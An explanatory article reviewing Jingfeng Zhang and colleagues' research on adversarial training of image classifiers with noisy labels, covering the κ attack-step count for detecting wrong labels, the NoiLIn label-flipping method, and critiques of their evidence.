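# Jingfeng Zhang's research on adversarial training with noisy labels

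## Adversarial training, wrong labels and the two papers

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their input. It alters each training image to make the current model misclassify it, then fits the model to the altered image with its original label. Most work on the method assumes that the labels are correct.

Jingfeng Zhang co-led two papers that drop the assumption that training labels are correct. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training memorises wrong labels less readily than ordinary training does, and that the number of attack steps needed to fool the model on an example helps identify wrong labels. In *NoiLin*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) deliberately added wrong labels to clean data to reduce a kind of overfitting specific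 to adversarial training.

### Finding the worst input, then fitting it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a small bound ε, to make the model err. For images, the bound usually applies to each pixel, so ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Standard training, which uses only natural (unaltered) data, gives little protection. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack. That attack had a far looser bound than 8/255, at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

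They wrote the remedy as a min-max problem. For n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, a model f with weights θ and a loss ℓ that grows as the prediction departs from the label, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed input. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD):

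$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\,\ell(f_\theta(x^{(t)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Each step moves every pixel by α in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Π pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. The loss has many separate peaks, which could in principle make the approximation poor, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

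Suppose a classifier takes a single number x and computes the score f(x) = wx + b, with w = 2 and b = 0. It predicts class +1 when the score is positive and class −1 when it is negative, so the boundary is at x = 0. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). Suppose also that the input is x = 0.4 and its true class is +1. With ε = 0.6 and α = 0.25, PGD may move the input anywhere between −0.2 and 1.0.

| PGD step | x under the right label (+1) | Loss | x under the wrong label (−1) | Loss |
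|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.95 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 2.13 |

Under the right label, PGD walks the input towards the boundary and crosses it at the second step. The third step would land on −0.35, and the projection returns it to −0.2. Under the wrong label the attack runs the other way, deeper into the territory of the true class, because that is where the loss for label −1 is highest. The model also disagrees with the wrong label before the attack has taken any step at all. (The count of steps, two in one case and zero in the other, is the geometry value κ on which the 2021 paper builds.)

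Adversarial training uses the label twice, first to search for the altered input and then as the target when fitting the model to that input. In the toy case, one outer step with a learning rate of 0.5 under the right label moves the boundary from 0 to about −0.15, farther from the input. Under the wrong label, the boundary moves to about 0.28, most of the way to the input. An ordinary training step on the unaltered input with the same wrong label would have moved it only to 0.19. Taken alone, a wrong label therefore does more damage in adversarial training than in ordinary training, so the resistance that Zhu and colleagues report must have another source. They attribute it to the correctly labelled neighbours, whose altered copies cover the same region and outnumber the wrongly labelled ones.

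Standard PGD adversarial training uses PGD for the inner half of the recipe and is the baseline for nearly everything that follows. Mądry and colleagues used it to train a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The model's natural accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly, was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy, the share still classified correctly under a given attack, was 45.8% against PGD-20. The same architecture reached 95.2% natural accuracy with standard, non-adversarial training.

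TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, uses the label in only one of the two terms in its loss. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Hongyang Zhang, not Jingfeng, with Xing and colleagues, 2019) defines this loss as the sum of the ordinary loss on the natural image and a penalty on the largest difference between the model's predictions for the natural image and for an altered one. The search for the altered image compares the two predictions and does not use the label. A weight on the penalty controls the trade-off between natural accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered natural accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.1% to 56.6%.

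### Wrong labels and memorisation

A noisy label is a training label that is wrong, whether accidentally or deliberately. Experimenters usually start with a clean data set and flip a chosen fraction η of the labels, called the noise rate, so that they know which ones are wrong. Symmetric flipping replaces a label with a class drawn at random. Pair flipping replaces it with one fixed adjacent class, to imitate how human annotators confuse similar things.

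Pair flipping is much harder than symmetric flipping at the same noise rate. With ten classes and η = 0.4, about 60% of the images in each class keep their true label under both schemes. Symmetric flipping spreads the other 40% over nine wrong labels, about 4% each, so the true label is still by far the most common. Pair flipping gives all 40% the same wrong label, which leaves the true label with a much smaller lead.

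Standard networks learn from such data in two phases. They first pick up simple patterns that many images share. Correctly labelled images reinforce one another in this phase, so one wrongly labelled cat among thousands of cats has little effect. Once the common patterns no longer reduce the loss much, a large network has enough capacity to fit individual exceptions too, including wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues tracked this on CIFAR-10 with 20% and 40% symmetric flipping. For roughly the first 60 epochs (passes through the training data) of standard training, the network matched the given label far more often on correctly labelled images than on mislabelled ones. Its accuracy on the wrong labels then climbed quickly, and by epoch 100 the two accuracies were about the same. Accuracy on natural test images rose and then fell, and it fell further at the higher noise rate.

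Many methods for cleaning up labels rely on the gap between the phases. They treat a training image with a high loss as possibly mislabelled, which works only until the network memorises the wrong labels.

Wrong labels can still harm adversarial training. *Nrat*, a 2024 journal article on training sets that contain mislabelled samples, found that adversarial training typically performs worse as the noise rate rises. This is compatible with the 2021 result, which came from comparing adversarial training with standard training on the same noisy labels, not with adversarial training on cleaner labels.

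### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training is prone to overfitting even when every label is correct. Practitioners commonly run standard training for as long as they can, since test performance tends to keep improving after the network has fitted the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this works badly for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on the adversarial training examples kept falling. On the much larger ImageNet photographic data set, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. They named this effect robust overfitting and found it across four data sets, with two ways of measuring the size of the perturbation, and in TRADES as well as in standard PGD adversarial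 training.

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a smaller network trained for 200 epochs correctly classified 84% of the CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 43% of the test images. It had performed best at epoch 103.

Papers on the subject therefore report robust accuracy at both the best and the last checkpoint. The best is the saved model that scored highest during training, and the last is the model after the final epoch. Stopping early avoids most of the damage from overfitting. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point using 1,000 held-out training images and got 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored best on the test set itself. The usual remedies for overfitting did worse when training ran to the final epoch. Cutout, which masks a patch of each image, reached 51.2%, and mixup, which blends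 pairs of images and their labels, reached 50.9%. A method that raises accuracy only at the last checkpoint adds little to early stopping, so to be worth using for its robustness, it should raise accuracy at the best checkpoint too.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is one of the stronger attempts. It applies worst-case perturbations to the model's weights as well as to the image. Before each update, it shifts the weights in the direction that raises the adversarial loss, within a small bound relative to their size, computes the gradient there, and then removes the shift. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) later found that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations improved the best checkpoint somewhat, but large ones made it clearly worse.

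### Why PGD alone is a weak test

All the robust accuracies so far come from PGD or close relatives of it. They are upper bounds, because these attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two common reasons PGD misses them. One is the fixed step size α, which suits some models and not others. The other is the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for ℓ, whose gradient vanishes when a model is very confident.

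The toy classifier shows the second failure. Multiplying its score by 1,000 leaves the boundary at 0 and every prediction unchanged. But at x = 0.4 the gradient now contains a factor of about e⁻⁸⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. PGD starting there never moves, so the input counts as robust, even though the attack is allowed to reach −0.1, which the model still misclassifies.

Croce and Hein's answer is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when the scores are rescaled. FAB searches for a minimal change that moves the image across the decision boundary, and Square Attack uses no gradients and only queries the model. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Changing only the loss in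 the self-adjusting PGD, from cross-entropy to the ratio loss, lowered average robust accuracy across 43 models from 54.0% to 48.5%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum standard, not as the strongest possible attack. It is especially relevant to work on noisy labels because training on wrong labels changes how confident a model is, and that change can shift a PGD score even when robustness stays the same.

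### Authorship and publication

Jianing Zhu and Jingfeng Zhang contributed equally to the 2021 paper, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv that February with six co-authors. It takes κ from *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (ICLR 2021), an earlier paper by the two of them and four colleagues that assumed correct labels. Zhang and Xilie Xu contributed equally to NoiLIn. They first posted it in May 2021 as "Do Noisy Labels Always Hurt Adversarial Training?" and published it in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in 2022 as *NoiLin: Improving Adversarial Training and Correcting Stereotype of Noisy Labels*. Five people, including Zhang, co-wrote both NoiLIn and the February 2021 paper, so NoiLIn continues that work rather than independently checking it.

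Zhang's homepage, *Jingfeng Zhang*, lists him as a lecturer at the University of Auckland and a visiting scientist at the Japanese institute RIKEN, but its latest news item is from May 2024. An undated NYU Abu Dhabi page, also titled *Jingfeng Zhang*, lists him as a research associate in its robotics centre. The Abu Dhabi post is probably more recent, since the homepage does not mention it.

The 2021 paper by Zhu and colleagues seems never to have appeared at a conference or in a journal. The bibliography DBLP lists it as a preprint. ML Anthology's page for the name *Zhang, Jingfeng* lists 42 publications, including NoiLIn but not the 2021 paper. ML Anthology leaves out some journals, but Zhang's own list of selected publications covers several of those and also omits the paper.

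## Finding wrong labels by counting attack steps

In standard training, a network can fit a wrong label by changing its predictions only in a small island around the mislabelled point. Adversarial training works against such islands because it trains on altered copies of the correctly labelled neighbours, which the attack moves towards regions where the model errs. If a copy lands in the island, the next update pushes the predictions there back towards the correct class. The mislabelled point has the opposite effect, but its correctly labelled neighbours outnumber it.

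Zhu and colleagues call this the smoothing effect, and their method for finding wrong labels depends on it. If the network forms no island, its prediction already differs from the wrong label. If the island is thin, the prediction matches the wrong label, but an attack needs only a step or two to change it.

### Evidence for the smoothing effect

The simplest demonstration uses 23 random points in a unit square, split into two classes, with two of the labels wrong. Standard training of a small network produced an island around each mislabeled point. Zhu and colleagues then used adversarial training with ε = 0.08 and steps of 0.02, raising the number of PGD steps from one to four. The islands shrank with each extra step and were gone at four. Four steps of 0.02 reach the ε limit, so the experiment in effect widened the attack from 0.02 to 0.08. That fits the explanation, since copies moved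 farther from the original point cover more of the island.

A theorem in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) shows why islands reduce robustness. In a simplified case, the data fall into N clusters of radius ρ, each with a single class and an equal share of the data. A random fraction η of the labels is wrong. Once the training set has at least (N/η)·ln(N/δ) examples, every cluster contains a wrong label with probability at least 1 − δ. A classifier that fits every training label misclassifies the mislabeled example, and every other point in the cluster lies within 2ρ of it. An attacker who can move inputs by 2ρ can therefore cause an error on any input. With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, about 76,000 examples are enough.

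On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues looked for islands indirectly. They sampled 100 random points within ε = 0.031 of mislabelled training images and averaged the entropy of the model's predictions there,

$$H=-\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid x),$$

which is 0 for a model that is certain and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for one that gives all ten classes equal probability. Entropy was higher under adversarial training throughout, at both 20% and 40% symmetric flipping. Under standard training it fell steeply after epoch 60, when the network began to memorise. This is weak evidence for smoothing in particular. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident around every image, and the paper has no matching curve for correctly labelled ones.

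Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and a smaller network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They tested noise rates from 10% to 40%, with both symmetric and pair flipping. In standard training, the gap in accuracy between correctly and incorrectly labelled images closed by epoch 100, but it stayed large in adversarial training and was widest on MNIST. Adversarial training also fitted fewer wrong labels under pair flipping than under symmetric flipping at the same rate.

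Natural test accuracy showed the same pattern. On MNIST, adversarial training was nearly as accurate with wrong labels as without them. On CIFAR-10, more label noise still lowered accuracy, but accuracy did not fall late in training as it did with standard training. ResNets of 10 to 34 layers and a much wider network behaved the same way.

### The geometry value κ

The step count comes from Zhang and Zhu's earlier paper, *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). Its procedure sets a counter to 0 and runs K attack steps. Before each step, it checks whether the model still predicts the given label y on the current input, and adds 1 if so:

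$$\kappa(x,y)=\#\{\,t\in\{0,\dots,K-1\}:\ \arg\max f_\theta(x^{(t)})=y\,\}.$$

κ is the smallest number of steps that fools the model, unless the input crosses the boundary and comes back. The attack doesn't check the input after the final step, so κ = K includes both inputs that never fool the model and inputs that first fool it at the last step.

This example uses the one-dimensional classifier from the previous section, which has its boundary at 0. The attack again takes steps of 0.25 and may move an input by at most 0.6, but now it runs for ten steps. All three inputs are labeled +1.

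| Input x | Path of the attack | κ | Loss before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | already on the −1 side | 0 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | reaches −0.05 after one step | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.65, 0.40, then held at 0.30 | 10 | 0.15 |

The first input may be mislabeled, or the model may be wrong about it. The second is close to the decision boundary, for whatever reason. The attack cannot succeed on the third.

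The 2020 paper treats κ times the step size as a rough distance to the boundary. This can hold only for small values of κ. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the step size is 0.007 and the limit is 0.031, so a pixel can reach the limit in five steps. Later steps only adjust the change within that limit.

Zhang, Zhu and their colleagues wanted κ in order to weight the training images. They argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every altered image, and should spend what they have on images near the boundary. One of their weight functions is

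$$\omega=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big).$$

With λ = 0 and K = 10, an image with κ = 0 gets a weight of almost 1, one with κ = 5 gets 0.5, and one with κ = 10 gets less than 0.0001. The paper explicitly sets outliers aside and gives misclassified images a large weight. On a data set with wrong labels, that rule would put the most weight on the images that the 2021 paper treats as suspect.

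### κ compared with the loss

The usual way to find wrong labels is to look for a high loss. Zhu and colleagues objected that the right threshold changes with the rate and type of noise, and that under pair flipping the losses of correctly and incorrectly labeled images overlap. They plotted the distributions of the loss and the step count κ at five points in training. Under 20% symmetric flipping, the loss partly separated the two groups, but many images from both had the same values, and κ separated them more cleanly. Under 40% pair flipping, the losses overlapped heavily, but κ still separated most of the images.

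The only evidence for this is density plots. The paper does not report what share of the wrong labels a given cut-off catches (recall), or what share of the flagged labels are wrong (precision). The plots may also make κ look better than it is. Zhu and colleagues rescaled both measures so that the smallest value of each is 0 and the largest is 1, which means a single image with an enormous loss squeezes all the other losses together.

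The two measures are also less independent than the plots suggest, because κ = 0 means only that the model's prediction already differs from the label. With ten classes, a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means the given label has more than half the probability, so κ is at least 1. A loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 means some other class has a higher probability, so κ is 0. Images with the same loss can differ in whether κ is 0 only if that loss is between these values. Much of κ's advantage may therefore come from having a ready-made threshold. That threshold is whether the model's prediction matches the label, which anyone can check without running an attack.

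That threshold could also flag many correctly labelled images. In *Nrat*, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric flipping reached at best 81.8% natural accuracy on test images. Of the 50,000 training labels, 10,000 are wrong and 40,000 are right. If the model misclassified correctly labelled training images as often as test images, roughly 7,300 of them would have κ = 0. Even if κ = 0 also caught every wrong label, about four in ten flagged images would be correctly labelled. Models usually do better on training images than on test images, so the number of false alarms is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

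Many of those false alarms would be unusual images. Zhu and colleagues displayed random CIFAR-10 and MNIST images at different values of κ. Those with κ = 10 (or 40 on MNIST, where the attack takes 40 steps) were typical of their class. Those with low κ included a deer against a confusing background and an oddly shaped 8. Smoothing also explains this, since an unusual deer, like a mislabelled frog, has few similar images with the same label nearby to keep the boundary away from it. Zhu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because κ can separate low-loss images into typical and rare ones.

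Sanyal and colleagues inspected by hand every training error of models trained with PGD adversarial training and with TRADES. Both kinds of model failed to fit some of the wrong labels in the original data sets, which supports the claim that adversarial training resists label noise. They also failed to fit unusual but correctly labelled images. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that the methods cannot distinguish these images from mislabelled ones, which is a problem for someone cleaning labels. The researchers attribute part of the loss in natural accuracy to the failure to fit unusual images, since test sets contain similar ones.

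Artificial noise makes wrong labels look easier to find than they are in human-labeled data. Random flipping mostly changes the labels of ordinary images, and an ordinary car labeled "frog" is easy to spot. Human annotators are more likely to mislabel ambiguous images, for which a low κ is least informative. Pair flipping has the same problem because it also picks images at random.

### The robust annotator

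The main application of κ in the 2021 paper is a model that labels new images even when an attacker has altered them and some of its own training labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric flipping, using ordinary adversarial training for the first 40 epochs. After that, in every batch of 128 images, the procedure

1. computes κ and the loss for each image;
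2. selects images with κ below 2 whose loss is also among the highest 20% of the batch, about 26 images;
3. replaces their labels with the model's current predictions;
4. generates adversarial examples with the updated labels and trains on them.

Although the threshold is 2, only images with κ = 0 can get a new label. If κ is 1, the model predicts the given label on the unaltered image, so replacing the label with the prediction changes nothing. There may be occasional exceptions if the count starts from a slightly randomised image. The rule in effect relabels an image when the model's prediction differs from its label and the loss is high, and the number of attack steps hardly matters.

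The 20% cut-off equals the true noise rate, which someone with a real data set would have to guess. A 20% cut-off would miss at least half of the wrong labels in a typical batch if 40% of the labels were wrong. Zhu and colleagues criticize the use of the loss for the same dependence on the noise rate.

They tested the annotator on CIFAR-10 test images, treated as unlabelled, and altered a growing share of them with PGD-20. An annotator from standard training on clean labels did best when no image was altered, but its accuracy dropped sharply once the altered share passed 20%, and its labels were useless when every image was altered. The robust annotator remained useful, and with all images altered it was more accurate than an annotator from plain adversarial training on the same noisy labels. The gain looks modest, as the close-up plot of the adversarially trained annotators spans only 51%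 to 66% accuracy. The comparison also lacks an annotator that relabels by loss alone, so it cannot show that κ helped.

κ has a second use as a confidence score. Zhu and colleagues drew 2,000 test images at random, five times over, and labelled them with a model trained on 20% symmetric flipping. Most images had κ = 10, and the model was usually right about them. It was right much less often for values up to 6, and too few images fell between 7 and 9 to give a stable estimate. They propose κ as an alternative to the model's own predicted probability, but did not compare the two. They also leave open which label they used for the count. An unlabelled image has only the model's prediction. If they used the true test labels, κ = 0 would mean a wrong prediction by definition.

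### Objections to step counts

Four of the 2021 paper's co-authors soon helped write *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which criticizes κ for taking only a few values and depending on the path of the attack. In its example, ordinary PGD stalled after 14 steps and had not fooled the model after 50, so the image counted as very robust. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the model on the same image at about the 15th step. The paper also reports vulnerable images among those with the maximum κ of 10.

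Their replacement is the probability of the given label minus the probability of the most likely other class. It varies continuously, and computing it on an unaltered image requires no attack. Like the loss, it depends only on the model's output.

Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, likewise call κ heavily dependent on the path, and point to the weakness of κ-weighted models against AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues had measured this weakness with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Compared with equal weights, weighting by κ raised robust accuracy under PGD-100 from 48.9% to 54.8%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.9% to 33.4%. Weighting by their own margin gave 44.2% under AutoAttack, no better than equal weights.

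Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, reached a similar result with a simpler change. They multiplied the model's scores by 10 inside the PGD attack, which restored gradients missing from the ordinary attack. This lowered the robust accuracy of a κ-weighted model from 53.8% to 43.9%, but weakened the attack against a model trained with standard PGD adversarial training.

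These results are stronger evidence against using κ as a weight than against using it to detect wrong labels. Path dependence matters most when κ is high, where a stalled attack is mistaken for robustness, so it undermines the confidence score and the method of sorting images into typical and rare. It hardly affects κ = 0, which depends on the prediction before the attack begins.

More recent evidence for step counts is weak. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. Two of them, adversarially trained with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, had similar average losses under attack (0.39 and 0.44) but robust accuracies of 8.4% and 68.2%. The distribution of steps to failure clearly separated the two. But the losses were measured at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies were also close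 (73.0% and 75.3%), so similar losses are to be expected. Durgule also excluded images that a model misclassified before the attack, which removes the cases with κ = 0, and did not study wrong labels.

### How far the resistance goes

The smoothing effect requires a majority of correct labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) removed that majority by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Standard PGD adversarial training failed to fit these labels at all, while TRADES fitted nearly 100% of them, on both the natural and the altered images. The two methods differed in the same way on other data sets and with other network designs.

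Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to optimisation. TRADES has a separate loss term for natural images, so the network memorises those first and their altered copies later. PGD adversarial training has to fit the altered images from the start, and its gradients change abruptly from one update to the next. Larger networks did not help it fit the random labels, but it did fit them when training started with the loss on natural images and gradually shifted to the adversarial loss.

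Depending on the training method, a network can therefore memorise wrongly labelled examples and their altered copies. Unstable gradients may also explain why networks do not fit wrong labels at noise rates of 20% or 40%, and the 2021 experiments do not separate this explanation from smoothing.

Longer training weakens the resistance further. *Nrat* reports the following accuracies for standard PGD adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, over 200 epochs.

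| Symmetric flipping | Natural, best | Natural, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% | 85.7% | 47.4% | 41.8% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 76.9% | 46.0% | 29.2% |
| 40% | 77.3% | 69.2% | 44.4% | 26.7% |

With 40% wrong labels, robust accuracy was only 3 points lower at the best checkpoint but 15 points lower at the last. Natural accuracy also declines late in training, which *Nrat* calls double overfitting. Zhu and colleagues did not see this decline in 2021, which may be partly because they stopped training after 100 epochs, although the *Nrat* experiments also used lower initial learning rates for some noise levels to keep training stable. TRADES suffered more, as the random-label experiments would suggest, and its natural accuracy fell from 75.8% to 60.2% at 40% flipping.

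The remedy in *Nrat* does not try to find the wrong labels. It replaces the cross-entropy term in TRADES with a loss whose values over all K possible labels add up to a constant C. Under symmetric flipping at rate η, the expected loss is then

$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)\,\ell(f(x),y)+\frac{\eta\,C}{K-1},$$

where y is the true label. For ten classes and η = 0.4, this is 0.56 times the clean loss plus a constant, so the same model minimises both. The method also makes the penalty on differing predictions symmetric. At the last checkpoint with 40% symmetric flipping, it reached 47.2% under AutoAttack, against 24.5% for TRADES. Changing the first term alone gave 44.1%, so most of the gain comes from there.

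Some of the other figures are hard to believe. The method's best AutoAttack result is 55.4% with 20% wrong labels but only 46.3% with none. When labels were flipped between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, at a rate of 40%, its last checkpoint scored 37.4%, slightly below the 38.9% for the last checkpoint of TRADES.

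## Adding wrong labels on purpose: the NoiLIn method

NoiLIn starts with clean labels and flips a new random selection of them every epoch. Zhang and colleagues observed that altered images from different classes can end up mixed together, so that the original label no longer clearly fits. They reasoned that some randomness in the labels might help.

### Where to flip the labels

A flipped label can affect the search for the altered image, the fitting of the model to it, or both. Zhang and colleagues compared these options using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and ten PGD steps. They trained for 120 epochs, cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 60 and 90, and drew new symmetric flips for every batch.

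Flipping labels only in the search (the inner maximisation) raised natural accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, and both effects grew with the noise rate. As with the toy classifier, a wrong label makes PGD move the image away from the boundary. The model then trains on this harmless image with its correct label, which is much like training on the natural image. To check this, Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every epoch. When the attack used wrong labels, the model's loss on the attacked images, measured against the correct labels, was almost the same as its loss on the natural images.

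Flipping labels only in the outer minimisation, the step that fits the model, reduced robust overfitting. Robust accuracy at the end of training rose with the noise rate up to 30%. Zhang and his colleagues show no higher rates because more noise destabilised training or made it fail. They attribute the benefit to variety, since the model is trained on the same image with different labels over time. In 30 training images they tracked, the loss and the gradient varied more across epochs with flips than without. But changing a label changes the loss almost by definition, so this does not show that variety prevents overfitting.

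Using the same flipped labels in both halves had nearly the same effect, with slightly better robustness. This is ordinary adversarial training on labels that keep changing. The model still has to fit wrong labels, and the attack is weaker only on the mislabeled images.

Robustness dropped slightly when the flips in the two halves affected different images. When 30% of labels are flipped in each half, with no overlap, 30% of the batch gets a harmless alteration and another 30% gets a wrong label. That leaves 40% for normal adversarial training, compared with 70% when the flips coincide.

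### The algorithm

NoiLIn uses the same flips in both halves and adjusts the noise rate η during training. It starts at η = 0.05, and in each epoch it

1. flips a random fraction η of the original training labels;
2. trains on them for one epoch with any adversarial training method;
3. measures robust accuracy A under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out training images with clean labels;
4. multiplies η by 1 + γ, up to a maximum, if robust accuracy has fallen.

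The test for a fall at epoch e compares two sliding sums:

$$\sum_{i=e-\tau}^{e}A_i\;<\;\sum_{j=e-\tau-1}^{e-1}A_j .$$

It looks like a comparison of moving averages, which would smooth out chance variation. But the sums share every term from e − τ to e − 1, and cancelling those leaves

$$A_e<A_{e-\tau-1}.$$

With τ = 10, the rule compares robust validation accuracy with its value 11 epochs earlier and ignores the epochs in between. An accuracy near 50% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone can trigger an increase in the noise rate.

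The rule will probably also miss the start of robust overfitting, because for about 11 epochs after the first learning-rate cut, it compares the new values with the lower ones from before the cut.

For standard PGD adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues set γ = 0.1 and the maximum noise rate to 0.6. The rate after n increases is 0.05 × 1.1ⁿ, so it is 0.596 after 26 increases and reaches the maximum on the 27th. For TRADES, they set γ = 0.05 and the maximum to 0.4, which takes 43 increases to reach. Even at a rate of 0.6, the true label is still the most common under symmetric flipping, at 40% against less than 7% for each wrong class. The gradual rise also keeps the noise rate low early in training, when high rates do the most damage.

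### Gains at the best and last checkpoints

The accuracies below are percentages on CIFAR-10 with symmetric flipping. TRADES-AWP combines TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation. Temporal ensembling, which Dong and colleagues proposed to counter robust overfitting, keeps a running average of the model's predictions for each training image and penalises new predictions that differ from that average.

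| Network and method | Natural, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard PGD training | 81.97 | 48.09 | 43.30 |
| ResNet-18, with NoiLIn | 82.97 | 48.74 | 47.93 |
| Wide ResNet, standard PGD training | 87.00 | 51.06 | 45.29 |
| Wide ResNet, with temporal ensembling | 85.84 | 52.21 | 50.32 |
| Wide ResNet, with NoiLIn | 85.92 | 52.50 | 50.62 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 84.92 | 52.54 | 47.95 |
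| Wide ResNet, TRADES with temporal ensembling | 85.25 | 52.56 | 50.09 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES with NoiLIn | 84.39 | 53.14 | 50.16 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES-AWP | 84.48 | 55.88 | 54.91 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES-AWP with NoiLIn | 86.69 | 56.12 | 55.89 |

At the last checkpoint, NoiLIn adds about 5 points of robust accuracy to standard PGD training on both networks. At the best checkpoint, it adds 0.65 points on ResNet-18 and 1.44 on the Wide ResNet, where it also lowers natural accuracy by about a point. Stopping standard training at its best checkpoint gives 48.09% on ResNet-18, slightly more than NoiLIn's 47.93% at the end of training. With TRADES, stopping early beats NoiLIn's last checkpoint by more than 2 points.

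With a cyclic learning-rate schedule, NoiLIn on ResNet-18 reached its best result, 49.05%, in the final epoch, which would remove the need to choose a checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues did not report standard training with that schedule, so the label flips may not be the only cause of this result.

With TRADES-AWP, by contrast, NoiLIn mainly improves natural accuracy, by 2.2 points at the best checkpoint, while robustness stays about the same. The baseline may be a little weak. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists the original TRADES-AWP model at 85.36% natural and 56.17% robust accuracy. Compared with that model, NoiLIn gains 1.3 points of natural accuracy and no robustness. The penalty weight in TRADES already trades robustness for natural accuracy, so a comparison at several weights would show whether NoiLIn improves on that trade-off.

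NoiLIn and temporal ensembling are nearly tied on the Wide ResNet. With standard training, they differ by 0.3 points at both checkpoints, about the size of the variation between runs. Temporal ensembling looks stronger in Dong and colleagues' own ResNet-18 experiments, where it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.74% to 50.59% at the best checkpoint and from 41.84% to 49.62% at the last. They trained for 200 epochs, so their figures are not directly comparable with NoiLIn's, but the gain of almost 3 points at the best checkpoint is much larger than NoiLIn's 0.65.

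Zhang and colleagues argue that NoiLIn is simpler and has fewer settings to tune. It needs no extra loss term and doesn't store a prediction for every image. But it has four settings (the starting rate, the maximum, τ and γ), while temporal ensembling has a momentum, a penalty weight and a schedule for phasing in the penalty.

### Larger perturbations and extra data

NoiLIn helps more when the attacker can change the image more. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-18 at five perturbation limits (ε) from 8/255 to 16/255. As ε increased, robust overfitting grew worse and NoiLIn's advantage at the best checkpoint grew. The best-checkpoint gains are better evidence for the method than the last-checkpoint gains, because early stopping does not explain them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to larger perturbations making the classes overlap more, so that a single certain label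 becomes less appropriate. They show these results only as curves.

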